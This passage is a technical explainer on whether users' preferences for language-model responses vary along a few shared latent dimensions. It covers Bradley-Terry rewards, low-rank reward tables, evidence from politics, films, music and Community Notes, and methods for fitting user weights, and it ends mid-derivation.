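# The low-dimensional preference assumption in personalized alignment: when a few latent dimensions capture user preferences, and how to test it

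## What the low-dimensional assumption claims

Personalized alignment fits a language model's answers to the preferences of individual users rather than to those of people in general. A model of one person's preferences, trained from scratch, typically needs thousands of that person's judgements, and hardly anyone will give more than a few dozen. Many methods therefore make the low-dimensional assumption, which is that people's preferences differ along only a few shared dimensions, such as how long or how formal an answer should be. A developer who has learned those dimensions from many users can then estimate a new user's position on them from a handful of questions.

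The evidence for the low-dimensional assumption is mixed. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested a method based on the assumption with 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted individual weights to two large datasets of real people's choices and found that the weights gave no reliable improvement over a single reward function for everybody. The two groups measured different things, so we need an exact statement of the assumption to compare their results.

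### From choices to a reward

In a preference comparison, a person reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. Developers collect these choices because people can recognize a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

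The reward has no unit of its own. What ties it to behaviour is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers $y_1$. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

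This formula does not depend on who is choosing. Suppose that 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that a developer who cannot tell users apart has two options. The system can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A system that knew which answer each user preferred could please them all.

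Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same fitted reward. If 51% of people prefer the first answer and 49% prefer the second, the reward gap is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. The gap is the same if everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the first answer 51 times in 100. Pooled training treats both cases as near-indifference. In terms of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, it aggregates votes without anyone having chosen the voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies the rule. With unlimited comparisons and a reward free to take any value for each response, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. This rule favors answers that nobody much minds over answers that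 some people love and others hate. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences. In its illustration, the model follows only the majority group's preferences.

Barreto and colleagues also show that when all users agree, a reward model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and may need more training examples to reach the same accuracy.

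### The formula and the table

A developer could go to the other extreme and train a separate reward model $r_u$ for every user $u$, and would run out of data at once. The low-dimensional assumption is a middle course:

$$r_u(x,y) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are reward components common to all users. Together they form the shared basis, and $K$ is the number of dimensions. The user weights $w_{u1}, \dots, w_{uK}$ measure how much user $u$ values each component, with negative weights for components the user dislikes. Each component can be a large neural network and can depend on the prompt and the response in any way. The formula is linear only in how it combines the components into one user's reward.

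Three groups published the low-dimensional assumption in 2025, each using a different letter for the number of dimensions, $K$. Shenfeld and colleagues use $J$, Barreto and colleagues use $d$, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use $B$ in *LoRe*.

Bose and colleagues also state the assumption in terms of a table, or matrix, with a row for each user, a column for each item (a prompt together with one response), and the user's reward for the item in each cell. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of basic rows that can be multiplied by constants and added to produce every row. If the formula holds exactly, the $K$ components supply the basic rows, so the rank is at most $K$, and it equals $K$ when no component is redundant. A matrix of 1,000 users and 10,000 items has ten million cells, but if its rank is five, they are all determined by five weights for each user and five scores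 for each item, or 55,000 numbers in total.

The idea comes from recommender systems. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) fitted a low-rank table to people's choices between pairs of items, on the intuition that each person judges by a small set of features common to all the items. A film catalogue contains a fixed number of films, but a language model can produce more responses than anyone could list. Applying the idea to language models therefore means replacing each item's stored score with a function that computes the score from the text, so that responses nobody has rated can also be scored.

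### Four users, six responses

Take a technical question ("Why is my database query slow?") and a non-technical one ("What should I write in a colleague's birthday card?"). D1, D2 and D3 are responses to the database question, and C1, C2 and C3 are responses to the card question. Suppose people judge these responses only by length and formality. Each user's weights for length and formality appear in brackets, in that order.

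| | D1 | D2 | D3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Length score* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Formality score* | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ana (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Chloe (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dev (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Ben dislikes length and likes formality, so his reward for D1 is −1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = −2. Ana's reward for C1 is 2 higher than her reward for C2, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she picks C1 with probability 88%. Ben's reward is −1 for both, so he is equally likely to pick either.

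The four rows of rewards have rank two, but length and formality are not the only two components that can produce them. Chloe's row is Ana's minus Ben's, and Dev's is minus half the sum of Ana's and Ben's, so "Ana's taste" and "Ben's taste" serve just as well as components. Chloe's weights then become (1, −1) and Dev's (−½, −½), and every reward stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both note that, in general, one can mix the components by any invertible transformation, undo the mixing in the weights, and leave all predictions unchanged. The data can therefore determine only the span, the set of all reward functions that some choice of weights can produce. Names such as "formality" are interpretations that people add to single components afterwards.

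Another user, Elif, likes length on technical questions and otherwise has no preference. Her row is 2, 1, 0 for the database responses and 0, 0, 0 for the card responses. Let $a$ be her weight for length and $b$ her weight for formality. C1 scores one point higher than C2 on both length and formality, so her indifference between them requires $a + b = 0$. C2 scores one point higher than C3 on length and two points lower on formality, so her indifference between those requires $a - 2b = 0$. The only solution is $a = b = 0$, but a user with those weights would also be indifferent among the database responses. Elif is not, so no pair of weights describes her.

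A fitting program will still return a pair of weights for her. For example, a length weight of 0.5 predicts that she picks D1 over D2 62% of the time, and C1 over C2 62% of the time. She actually picks D1 73% of the time and is indifferent between C1 and C2. Neither prediction is obviously wrong, and the program gives no warning.

We can fix this by adding a third component, "length on a technical question", with scores 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Elif's weights are then (0, 0, 1), and the table of five users has rank three. The extra dimension is needed because the users differ in when they care about length. If all five cared about length only on technical questions, the new component could replace the old one and two dimensions would be enough.

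The rank of a reward table can change even when no user's choices do. Adding 1 to every number in Dev's row doesn't change his choices, since choices depend on differences. But his new row (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1) is no longer a combination of length and formality, so the rank of the original four-user table rises from two to three. Gleich and Lim (2011), in *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, warned of this with star ratings, where writing the same opinions as 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 changes the rank. We can avoid this by counting dimensions in a table whose columns are pairs of responses to the same prompt and whose cells hold differences in reward, because the arbitrary zero point cancels when rewards are subtracted.

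### What K counts and what it does not

$K$ is distinct from the width of an embedding, which is how many numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. Bose and colleagues compute their components from embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and Eldagla and colleagues use the same width with values of $K$ from 1 to 20. In both cases each component is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, learned from many people, and a new user supplies only the $K$ weights. If rewards are linear in the embedding, the rank of the reward table cannot exceed 4,096. $K$ can still be far smaller than that, because two texts can differ in thousands of ways that readers don't disagree about. The number of users also limits how many dimensions a study can find. A panel of four people cannot reveal more than four, however much people vary in general, so a low count from a small panel is weak evidence that preferences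 are low-dimensional.

$K$ also doesn't count the topics people care about. Ana may ask about databases, cooking and tax law, but if she wants the same length and formality for all of them, two dimensions are enough to describe her preferences. Topics increase $K$ when people's weights change from one topic to another, and change differently for different people. With ten topics, two traits and unrelated weights on every topic, $K$ can reach twenty. A single topic can also need many dimensions if people disagree about it in many unrelated ways.

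The distinction with the most consequences is between the rank of the table and the number of dimensions along which users *differ*. Suppose that everyone in the example also values accuracy, with a weight of 3. The rank goes up by one (provided that accuracy does not simply track length and formality), and yet the users differ along the same two dimensions as before. A population in perfect agreement has a table of rank one, the lowest there is short of a table of zeros. Eldagla and colleagues make the separation explicit by splitting each user's weights into two parts,

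$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is common to everybody and $\delta_u$ is the individual's departure from it. The common part defines the population direction, the single reward function that best fits all users together. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero and predicting again shows what the individual parts were worth. A low-rank model can fit a dataset well with all its success due to $\bar{w}$, so good fit at small $K$ does not by itself support personalization.

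Values of $K$ from different papers are also hard to compare, because they depend on which weights a method allows. Bose and colleagues require nonnegative weights that sum to one. To represent Ben, who dislikes length, their method needs a separate component for brevity, while a method that allows negative weights can give him a weight of −1 on length.

### Four claims under one name

"Preferences are low-dimensional" can mean any of four things:

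- (a) The table of rewards, for the users and items at hand, is approximately of low rank.
- (b) A basis learned from some users also covers other users.
- (c) A user's weights stay the same across prompts and tasks.
- (d) $K$ is small enough to estimate a new user's weights from the comparisons that user will actually give.

Each can fail while others hold, so each needs its own test.

Claim (a) concerns people who are already in the data. To test it, the developer holds out some of each user's comparisons, fits the model to the rest, and measures how accurately it predicts the user's held-out choices. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalization. The claim includes the word "approximately" because no real table has an exact low rank. It holds if the part of people's rewards that $K$ components miss would change few of their choices. $K$ must also be small, because with enough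 components the model amounts to a separate reward model for each user, and the claim becomes trivially true.

For claim (b), the held-out comparisons must come from new people, which Barreto and colleagues call inter-user generalization. Suppose that a sixth user, Farah, judges every answer by its jokes. The basis from the table contains no score for humour, so no weights describe her, and asking her more questions will not help while the basis stays fixed. Nor will more comparisons from Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Similarly, Barreto and colleagues' bound on the difference between a model's training error and its error on the whole population includes a term that only more raters can reduce, however many comparisons each one supplies. The volunteer study of Shenfeld and colleagues relied on a strong form of claim (b), because its basis came from simulated users, language models playing people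 with assigned tastes, and the 28 volunteers were real. Their 67% is some evidence that the basis carried over. It is weaker evidence for the individual weights, since answers adjusted to tastes the volunteers shared would also have beaten the default.

Elif is the counterexample to claim (c), and there is some sign that real people like her exist. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives two cases from existing datasets. One participant chose a neutral restatement of a post about wedding invitations but a fuller narrative of one about an insurance dispute. Another chose numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute study tips. These cases are only suggestive, because they rest on one choice per prompt. The rejected lasagne answer also contained no recipe, only the remark that recipes depend on taste, so a constant preference for useful answers would explain that choice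 equally well.

Even a real shift need not be a change of preference. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, discuss a robot in a kitchen whose stove has become hot. The owner now wants the robot to keep its distance because distance matters more for safety, but the owner's preference for safety over speed has not changed. In the formula, the change belongs in the component $\phi_k(x,y)$, which may depend on the context, and the weight can stay constant. So whether claim (c) holds depends partly on how good the basis is. The test is to estimate a user's weights on one kind of prompt and predict that user's choices on another. A random split of all prompts would not test this, because both kinds would appear in both the estimation data and the test data.

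Claim (d) is about how many answers a new user must give. Few-shot adaptation estimates that user's weights while the basis stays fixed. The computation is easy, since it is a logistic regression with $K$ unknowns and no false optima, but getting enough answers is difficult. Shenfeld and colleagues put the number needed at 10 to 20 well-chosen questions, and Barreto and colleagues report good adaptation from 30 comparisons, both largely on simulated users. Real datasets can have far fewer comparisons per user. PRISM, one of the two datasets that Eldagla and colleagues used, records the choices of about 1,500 people in 75 countries. When Bose and colleagues divided it for their experiments, a new user had fewer than four comparisons on average.

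A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so ten choices can separate at most 1,024 kinds of user. The main simulation of Barreto and colleagues has 8,192 kinds, one for each way of liking or disliking 13 features. Ten comparisons cannot identify such a user, but they were enough to predict about 70% of the user's other choices, so useful prediction does not require full identification. Prediction still requires more comparisons as $K$ grows. Park and colleagues proved for their finite tables that, with the numbers of users and items fixed, the comparisons required from each user rise in proportion to the rank, apart from logarithmic factors. Claim (d) is therefore in tension with the other three, because a developer can nearly always make (a), (b) or (c) hold by adding components, such as a third for Elif and a fourth for Farah, but each one is another number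 to estimate from the same few answers.

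## Reasons to expect few dimensions: votes, ratings and surveys

Political scientists, psychologists and builders of recommender systems have counted the dimensions of people's preferences for decades. Their counts range from one to more than a thousand, mostly because they studied different people judging different things. Before testing the low-dimensional assumption on a new population, researchers can use these findings to predict roughly how many dimensions to expect.

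### Legislators and citizens

The best case for few dimensions comes from roll-call votes, which record whether each legislator voted yes or no on a motion. In *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, Poole and Rosenthal place every legislator at a fixed point on a line, along with the two possible outcomes of each vote. Legislators tend to vote for the outcome nearer to them, with some randomness. The NOMINATE program estimates all the positions from the votes alone. In the US House and Senate, one liberal-conservative dimension correctly classifies about 80% of individual votes. In *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (1990), Poole and Rosenthal extended the analysis to every roll call from 1789 to 1985. They found one predominant dimension, a weaker second one in some periods, and very stable positions in the modern era.

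Getting some of that 80% right takes no information about individual legislators. If a motion passes by 70 votes to 30, predicting that everybody votes with the majority is right 70% of the time. Party leaders also decide which motions reach a vote and press members to follow the party, which gives legislators reasons to vote together that readers of chatbot answers don't have.

Ordinary citizens are much less organized. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, reanalysed a survey that put 13 policy questions to Americans in January 2014 and again in late February. The first wave had 1,137 respondents, of whom 513 also took part in the second. The model for person $i$'s answer to question $j$ in wave $t$ is

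$$y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $y^*$ is a position on a continuous scale, which cut points turn into one of the answers on offer. The number $\theta_i$ is the person's place on a dimension common to all the questions, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly question $j$ depends on it. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is a view that the person holds in both waves but that nothing else about the person's answers would predict. The rest, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, changes from one wave to the next.

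Averaged over the questions, the common dimension (ideology) accounts for 14% of the variation, idiosyncratic views for 42% and instability for 45%. So people do have real opinions, but about three quarters of the stable variation lies outside ideology. Views on immigration and marijuana, for instance, were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's ideology.

If tastes in text resemble opinions on policy, this limits few-shot adaptation. A system that learns about a user from some prompts and predicts the user's choices on others can use only the $\beta_j\theta_i$ part. Instability lowers the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach. The idiosyncratic part is predictable in principle, but only by asking the user about that same item. Lauderdale and colleagues could not distinguish idiosyncrasy from instability with the first wave alone, and preference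 data in which nobody judges the same pair twice has the same limitation.

Adding a second dimension raises the ideological share from 14% to 24% and leaves instability unchanged, so the gain comes from what had been counted as idiosyncrasy. The share also rises, to 20%, if the analysis uses only the direction in which people want policy to move, not how far. A choice between two responses also records only a direction, so 20% may be the better figure to apply to such choices.

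The population matters at least as much. On questions that both state legislators and citizens answered, one dimension explains 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. It explains 23% among citizens who know more about politics and 12% among those who know less, and the dimension differs between these two groups. Attitudes to guns and unions best predict other views in the low-knowledge group but are among the worst predictors in the high-knowledge group. A basis learned from one kind of user may therefore fit another kind badly, even when each kind has some low-dimensional structure.

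Freeze and Montgomery (2015), however, argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of citizens' preferences. But the 13 questions covered prominent issues, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect less prominent issues to produce more instability. The same may apply to comparisons of AI responses, since few people have a settled view on which of two explanations of a tax form is better.

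### Films, songs and notes

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, by about 500,000 customers of more than 17,000 films. It offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement on its own predictions. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the method behind the leading entries. It predicts user $u$'s rating of film $i$ as

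$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i \cdot p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far the film's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and $b_u$ is the same for the user's ratings. Suppose the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less. Before accounting for Joe's personal taste, the estimate of his rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The last term accounts for taste by combining the film's scores $q_i$ with the user's weights $p_u$, in the same way as the low-dimensional assumption.

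Koren and colleagues remark that the $b$ terms capture much of the signal. To see what this means for preference comparisons, subtract the predictions for two films $i$ and $j$:

$$\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{uj} = (b_i - b_j) + (q_i - q_j)\cdot p_u$$

The average and the user's generosity cancel. The difference $b_i - b_j$ is the same for everybody and belongs to the population direction, so only the last term depends on the user.

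Koren and colleagues say the personal term typically has 20 to 100 dimensions. The first two are easy to interpret: one runs from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Accuracy kept improving as they added more dimensions, up to 1,500 in their largest model, but the improvements were small. The typical error across all their models ranged from about 0.875 to 0.91 stars, compared with 0.9514 for Netflix's own system. They had enough data to support the added dimensions, because the average customer had rated some 200 films.

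Musical preferences look simpler. Rentfrow, Goldberg and Levitin (2011), in *The Structure of Musical Preferences*, recorded listeners' reactions to excerpts from many genres. Three studies converged on five factors: mellow, urban, sophisticated, intense and "campestral", which covers country and singer-songwriter styles. Shenfeld and colleagues cite this work to support the low-dimensional assumption.

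But these five factors depend on the listeners and the list of items. In *Exploring the musical taste of expert listeners*, ratings of 22 styles by a sample that included musicology students gave six factors, which explained 60% of the variance. Without those students, there were five factors, which explained 55%. A finer list of items reveals further differences. Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann (2023), in *You don't know a person('s taste) when you only know which genre*, asked 2,086 Germans about sub-genres as well as genres. Among the fans of each genre, they found four to six groups with distinct tastes. Some groups differed only in overall enthusiasm, but others preferred either the easier, mainstream variants of the genre or the harder, more sophisticated ones. A questionnaire about whole genres would have missed these differences. Similarly, a dataset that contrasts formal answers with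 casual ones cannot show how the preferences of people who like formal answers differ.

The lowest count outside politics comes from Birdwatch, the Twitter feature that X now calls Community Notes. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. Of these cases, this is the closest to judging a chatbot's answers, because the items are free text. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) fits the same formula the Netflix teams used, with a single dimension for the personal term, but then discards that term and ranks notes by the equivalent of $b_i$. The fit penalizes the $b$ terms five times as heavily as the personal one, so it attributes ratings to the raters' viewpoints wherever it can, and a note scores high only if people with different viewpoints found it helpful. In a survey, Republicans found the selected notes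 about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler rules, and Democrats about 3 points more.

So one dimension was enough to be useful, but that doesn't show that people's views of notes have only one dimension. The choice of $K = 1$ reflects the size of the dataset at least as much as the raters' views. A second dimension reduced the held-out error only from 0.076 to 0.073, but Wojcik and colleagues had just 124,241 ratings from 3,261 raters. They kept to one dimension to avoid overfitting and to keep the scores interpretable and reproducible, and they expected to add more as the number of contributors grew.

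### What a small basis cannot express

*Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) shows that a small $K$ restricts what a system can recommend. With one dimension, each item has a single score and each user a single weight. A positive weight ranks the items from highest score to lowest, a negative weight ranks them from lowest to highest, and no other ranking is possible. For language models, $K = 1$ means that only two of the candidate responses to a prompt can rank first, however many users there are.

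With $n$ items and $K$ dimensions, there are at most $n^{\min(L,\,2K)}$ different top-$L$ lists. The proof counts regions in the space of user weights. For each pair of items, a boundary separates users who prefer the first item from those who prefer the second. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions. All users in a region rank the items identically, so there are only as many rankings as regions. For example, six responses to one prompt form 15 pairs. In two dimensions, the boundaries are 15 lines through the origin, which cut the plane into at most 30 regions, so at most 30 of the 720 possible orders can occur.

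Most of the missing orders may be ones that nobody holds, so the count alone doesn't prove that users lose anything. Ohsaka and Togashi therefore also trained recommenders with different numbers of dimensions on films, songs and consumer reviews. The low-dimensional ones recommended popular items more and, on the two datasets where the researchers measured it, covered less of the catalogue. Some pairs of models had nearly equal accuracy but very different coverage, which a developer looking only at accuracy would miss. In the film and song experiments, "low" meant 64 dimensions, far more than most proposals for personalized alignment use.

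The damage can also grow over time. In a simulation, Ohsaka and Togashi recommended 50 items to each user, added to the training data the ones the user was known to like, retrained the model and repeated the process. On the film data, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than the 64-dimensional model in the first round. They did better afterwards because they collected feedback on a wider range of items. A single test on held-out data corresponds to the first round.

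### Large tables look low-rank anyway

A low-rank model can fit preference data well even when people judge by many traits. In *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, Udell and Townsend (2017) assume that every user and every item has a list of hidden traits, possibly thousands of them, and that each cell's value in the table is a smooth function of the two lists. They prove that a low-rank table can match every cell to within a fixed error, and that the rank needed grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

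The proof has two steps, and the first works even with a single trait. Let each user have a number $a$ and each response a number $b$, both between −1 and 1, and let the reward be $e^{ab}$. This equals

$$1 + ab + \frac{(ab)^2}{2} + \frac{(ab)^3}{6} + \frac{(ab)^4}{24} + \cdots$$

Each term multiplies a number for the user by a number for the response, so each adds one to the rank. The five terms shown reproduce every cell to within 0.01. The table takes several dimensions to describe, even though a single trait produced it.

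With many traits, the same expansion gives each user and each item a very long list of numbers, and the second step shortens these lists. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, much shorter lists can nearly preserve all the products between the original ones. The length required depends on the number of lists and the error tolerated, but not on the original length. Thousands of traits can therefore produce a table of comparatively low rank, and we can't infer the number of traits from the number of dimensions in either case.

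The theorem does not explain why someone might find five dimensions in a dataset of ordinary size. For $m$ users, $n$ items and an error of at most $\epsilon$ times the largest value, its bound on the rank is never below

$$8\left(1+\frac{2}{\epsilon}\right)^2\log(m+n+1)$$

and constants that depend on the function push it higher. If we allow an error of 10%, 1,000 users and 10,000 items give a bound of about 33,000 or more. The rank of such a table cannot exceed 1,000 anyway.

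Udell and Townsend's experiment is more instructive at this scale. They gave each row and column 1,000 random traits, represented by a point on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, and filled each cell with $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two points. For large tables and generous error tolerances, their estimate of the rank grew roughly logarithmically with table size. Part of the reason is that random points on such a sphere are all nearly the same distance apart. Almost every cell is therefore close to 0.135, typically differing by less than 0.01, so a table with 0.135 in every cell would be within their largest tolerance, 0.03, nearly everywhere, even though it would contain no information about any person.

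The same problem can arise with preference data. If users largely agree, a low-rank table can closely approximate every reward and still miss the small differences between users. Those differences determine which response a user prefers when two are about equally good. Udell and Townsend warn against explaining low rank after the fact, for example by saying that films fall into a few meaningful genres. A good low-rank fit is therefore weak evidence that a few meaningful traits explain users' preferences.

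### From fixed catalogues to free text

In all these fields, many people judged the same items. A legislator casts hundreds of roll-call votes in two years (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 2009, *X-Politics*), and colleagues vote on the same motions. The rounded averages for the other fields follow.

| | Judgements per person | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix films (Koren and colleagues) | 200 | 6,000 |
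| Birdwatch notes (Wojcik and colleagues) | 38 | 18 |
| Policy questions, first wave (Lauderdale and colleagues) | 13 | 1,137 |

When people write their own prompts to a language model, most responses are judged by only one person, so the reward model has to compute each response's scores from its text. If the model doesn't capture some quality of the text, such as whether a joke is funny, no fit can show that users disagree about it, and the estimate of $K$ will be too low.

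Users who see different items are also harder to compare. Birdwatch contributors mostly rated notes on posts they saw in their own feeds, so an author's followers were more likely to rate the notes on that author's posts. A programmer and a novelist who use the same chatbot will judge different kinds of answers. If their fitted weights differ, the cause may be their tastes or their prompts. Birdwatch raters overlapped on many notes, which helps separate differences in taste from differences in what they rated, but people who write their own prompts may have no items in common.

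The specific numbers of dimensions, one for Congress and five for music, therefore don't apply to preferences about text, but the general pattern probably does. A tester should expect a large component that everybody shares, one or two broad dimensions of disagreement that explain a modest part of the rest, and many smaller ones that become detectable only as each user supplies more data. If tastes in text resemble opinions on policy, any small set of dimensions will also miss a good deal of stable individual preference.

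## Choosing a model of the latent dimensions

The low-dimensional assumption can take several mathematical forms, and a developer has to choose one before fitting a model. The form determines which preferences a given number of dimensions can represent, how to locate a new user along those dimensions, and what the fitted values mean. Most published methods use a weighted sum of shared components, and the other forms are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

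### Weighted sums of learned rewards

The method of Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF, allows weights of either sign. A neural network takes a prompt and a response and outputs $K$ scores, one for each component. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the list of $K$ differences between the scores of two responses. The predicted probability that user $u$ picks the first response is $\sigma(w_u\cdot\Delta\phi)$, and training maximizes

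$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(a\; w_u\cdot\Delta\phi\big)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the user picked the first response and −1 otherwise.

This is hard to maximize because the weights and the components are both unknown. Suppose there is one user and one component, and the best reward gap for some comparison is 1. Then $w=1$ with $\Delta\phi=1$ fits perfectly, and so does $w=-1$ with $\Delta\phi=-1$. Halfway between these solutions, both numbers are zero and the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A procedure that improves the fit in small steps can get stuck at such points, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that the quality of the trained model varied a lot as a result.

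They therefore start from a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and the recorded choices in the cells. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the closest table of rank $K$ and splits it into user weights and scores. These are only starting values, because a recorded choice is a noisy estimate of a probability. A second stage improves them by maximizing the likelihood above, with a penalty on large user weights.

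The SVD step works only if several people judge the same pairs. If each pair has a single judge, and choices are coded as 1 or −1 and empty cells as 0, no two users' rows have a filled cell in the same column. The dimensions that the SVD returns are then the individual users, starting with those who made the most comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues use the same formula in their reward-feature models but skip the SVD. They take a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, replace its final layer with $K$ outputs, and train the network and the user weights together. They also tested whether training requires a record of who made each choice. In their simulation, fitting individual weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model worked no better than using none. Pooled training had apparently not produced the features the simulated raters disagreed about.

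Bose and colleagues, in LoRe, require each user's weights to be nonnegative and to sum to one. They also average the loss within each user before adding up the users, so someone with 100 comparisons counts no more than someone with ten. Their components come from an existing reward model, and they describe three ways to build them:

- train a linear layer on the model's frozen embeddings;
- train a small neural network on those embeddings;
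- also adjust the model's earlier layers, using a method called LoRA that adds relatively few parameters.

The experiments use the linear layer. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, five components need only 20,480 parameters. But a linear layer can use only information that the embedding already represents linearly.

"Low rank" can also describe the parameters of the users' reward models. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a matrix $BW_u$ to the parameters of a common model for each user, where $B$ is shared and $W_u$ is individual. This allows differences between users that no weighted sum of a few rewards could express. However, the rank in such a method is not comparable with $K$. At rank 8 and a layer width of 4,096, $W_u$ contains 32,768 numbers, far too many to estimate from a handful of comparisons.

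### Why a fixed basis makes adaptation easy

Once the components are fixed, $\Delta\phi$ is a known list of numbers for every comparison, and only the new user's $K$ weights are unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{s} \log\big(1+e^{-a_s\, w\cdot\Delta\phi_s}\big) + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $s$ runs over the user's comparisons and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The function $\log(1+e^{-t})$ is convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere. Here $t$ is linear in $w$, so each term is convex in $w$, and so is the sum. The penalty is bowl-shaped, which guarantees exactly one minimum, and any program for logistic regression will find it. The argument fails during training, because $t$ is then a product of two unknowns.

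For example, suppose the model has a single component, and a user picks the higher-scoring response in all three comparisons, where the scores differ by 1 each time. Without a penalty, the fit keeps improving as $w$ grows, so the predicted probability that the user picks the higher-scoring response approaches 100%. With $\beta=1$, the best weight is 0.88, and the predicted probability is 71%.

The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where every response has the same reward. The model therefore predicts probabilities near 50% for a user who has answered only one or two questions, even on comparisons where nearly everybody agrees. A developer can avoid this by penalizing only $\delta_u$, the user's departure from the common weights $\bar w$. The model then predicts that the user will choose as the population does, until the user's own answers outweigh the penalty.

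Shenfeld and colleagues also choose which questions to ask. They keep track of the matrix

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'(w\cdot\Delta\phi_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\Delta\phi_s^{\top} + \beta I$$

which measures how much information the answers so far contain about each direction of $w$. The factor $\sigma'$ is largest when the model expects an even split, so a question with a foregone conclusion adds little. The next question should have its $\Delta\phi$ in the direction where $H$ is smallest. After ten questions that contrast long answers with short ones, for example, that direction might be formality. The system then generates two responses whose scores differ in the required direction.

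### Signed and nonnegative weights

Suppose one user always wants longer answers and another always wants shorter ones. With signed weights, one component $v$ for length is enough, and the users' weights are 1 and −1. If weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, the only possible weight at $K=1$ is 1, so both users get the same reward function and the model is an ordinary reward model for the whole population.

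At $K=2$ the nonnegative form can use the components $v$ and $-v$. A user with weights $c$ and $1-c$ has the reward

$$c\,v + (1-c)(-v) = (2c-1)\,v$$

As $c$ goes from 0 to 1, the multiplier of $v$ goes from −1 to 1, so one signed column can represent every mixture of the two columns $v$ and $-v$. It can also represent users outside that range, because a signed weight can be larger than 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a user with a weight of 2 has the same taste as a user with a weight of 1 but follows it more consistently, choosing the response with a one-point lead 88% of the time instead of 73%. Nonnegative weights that sum to one can't describe a user who is more consistent than all the components.

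This might suggest that $K$ signed dimensions always require $2K$ nonnegative ones, but $K+1$ are enough for any fixed group of users. Since the weights sum to one, we can eliminate the first weight:

$$r_u = \phi_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{K} w_{uk}\,(\phi_k-\phi_1)$$

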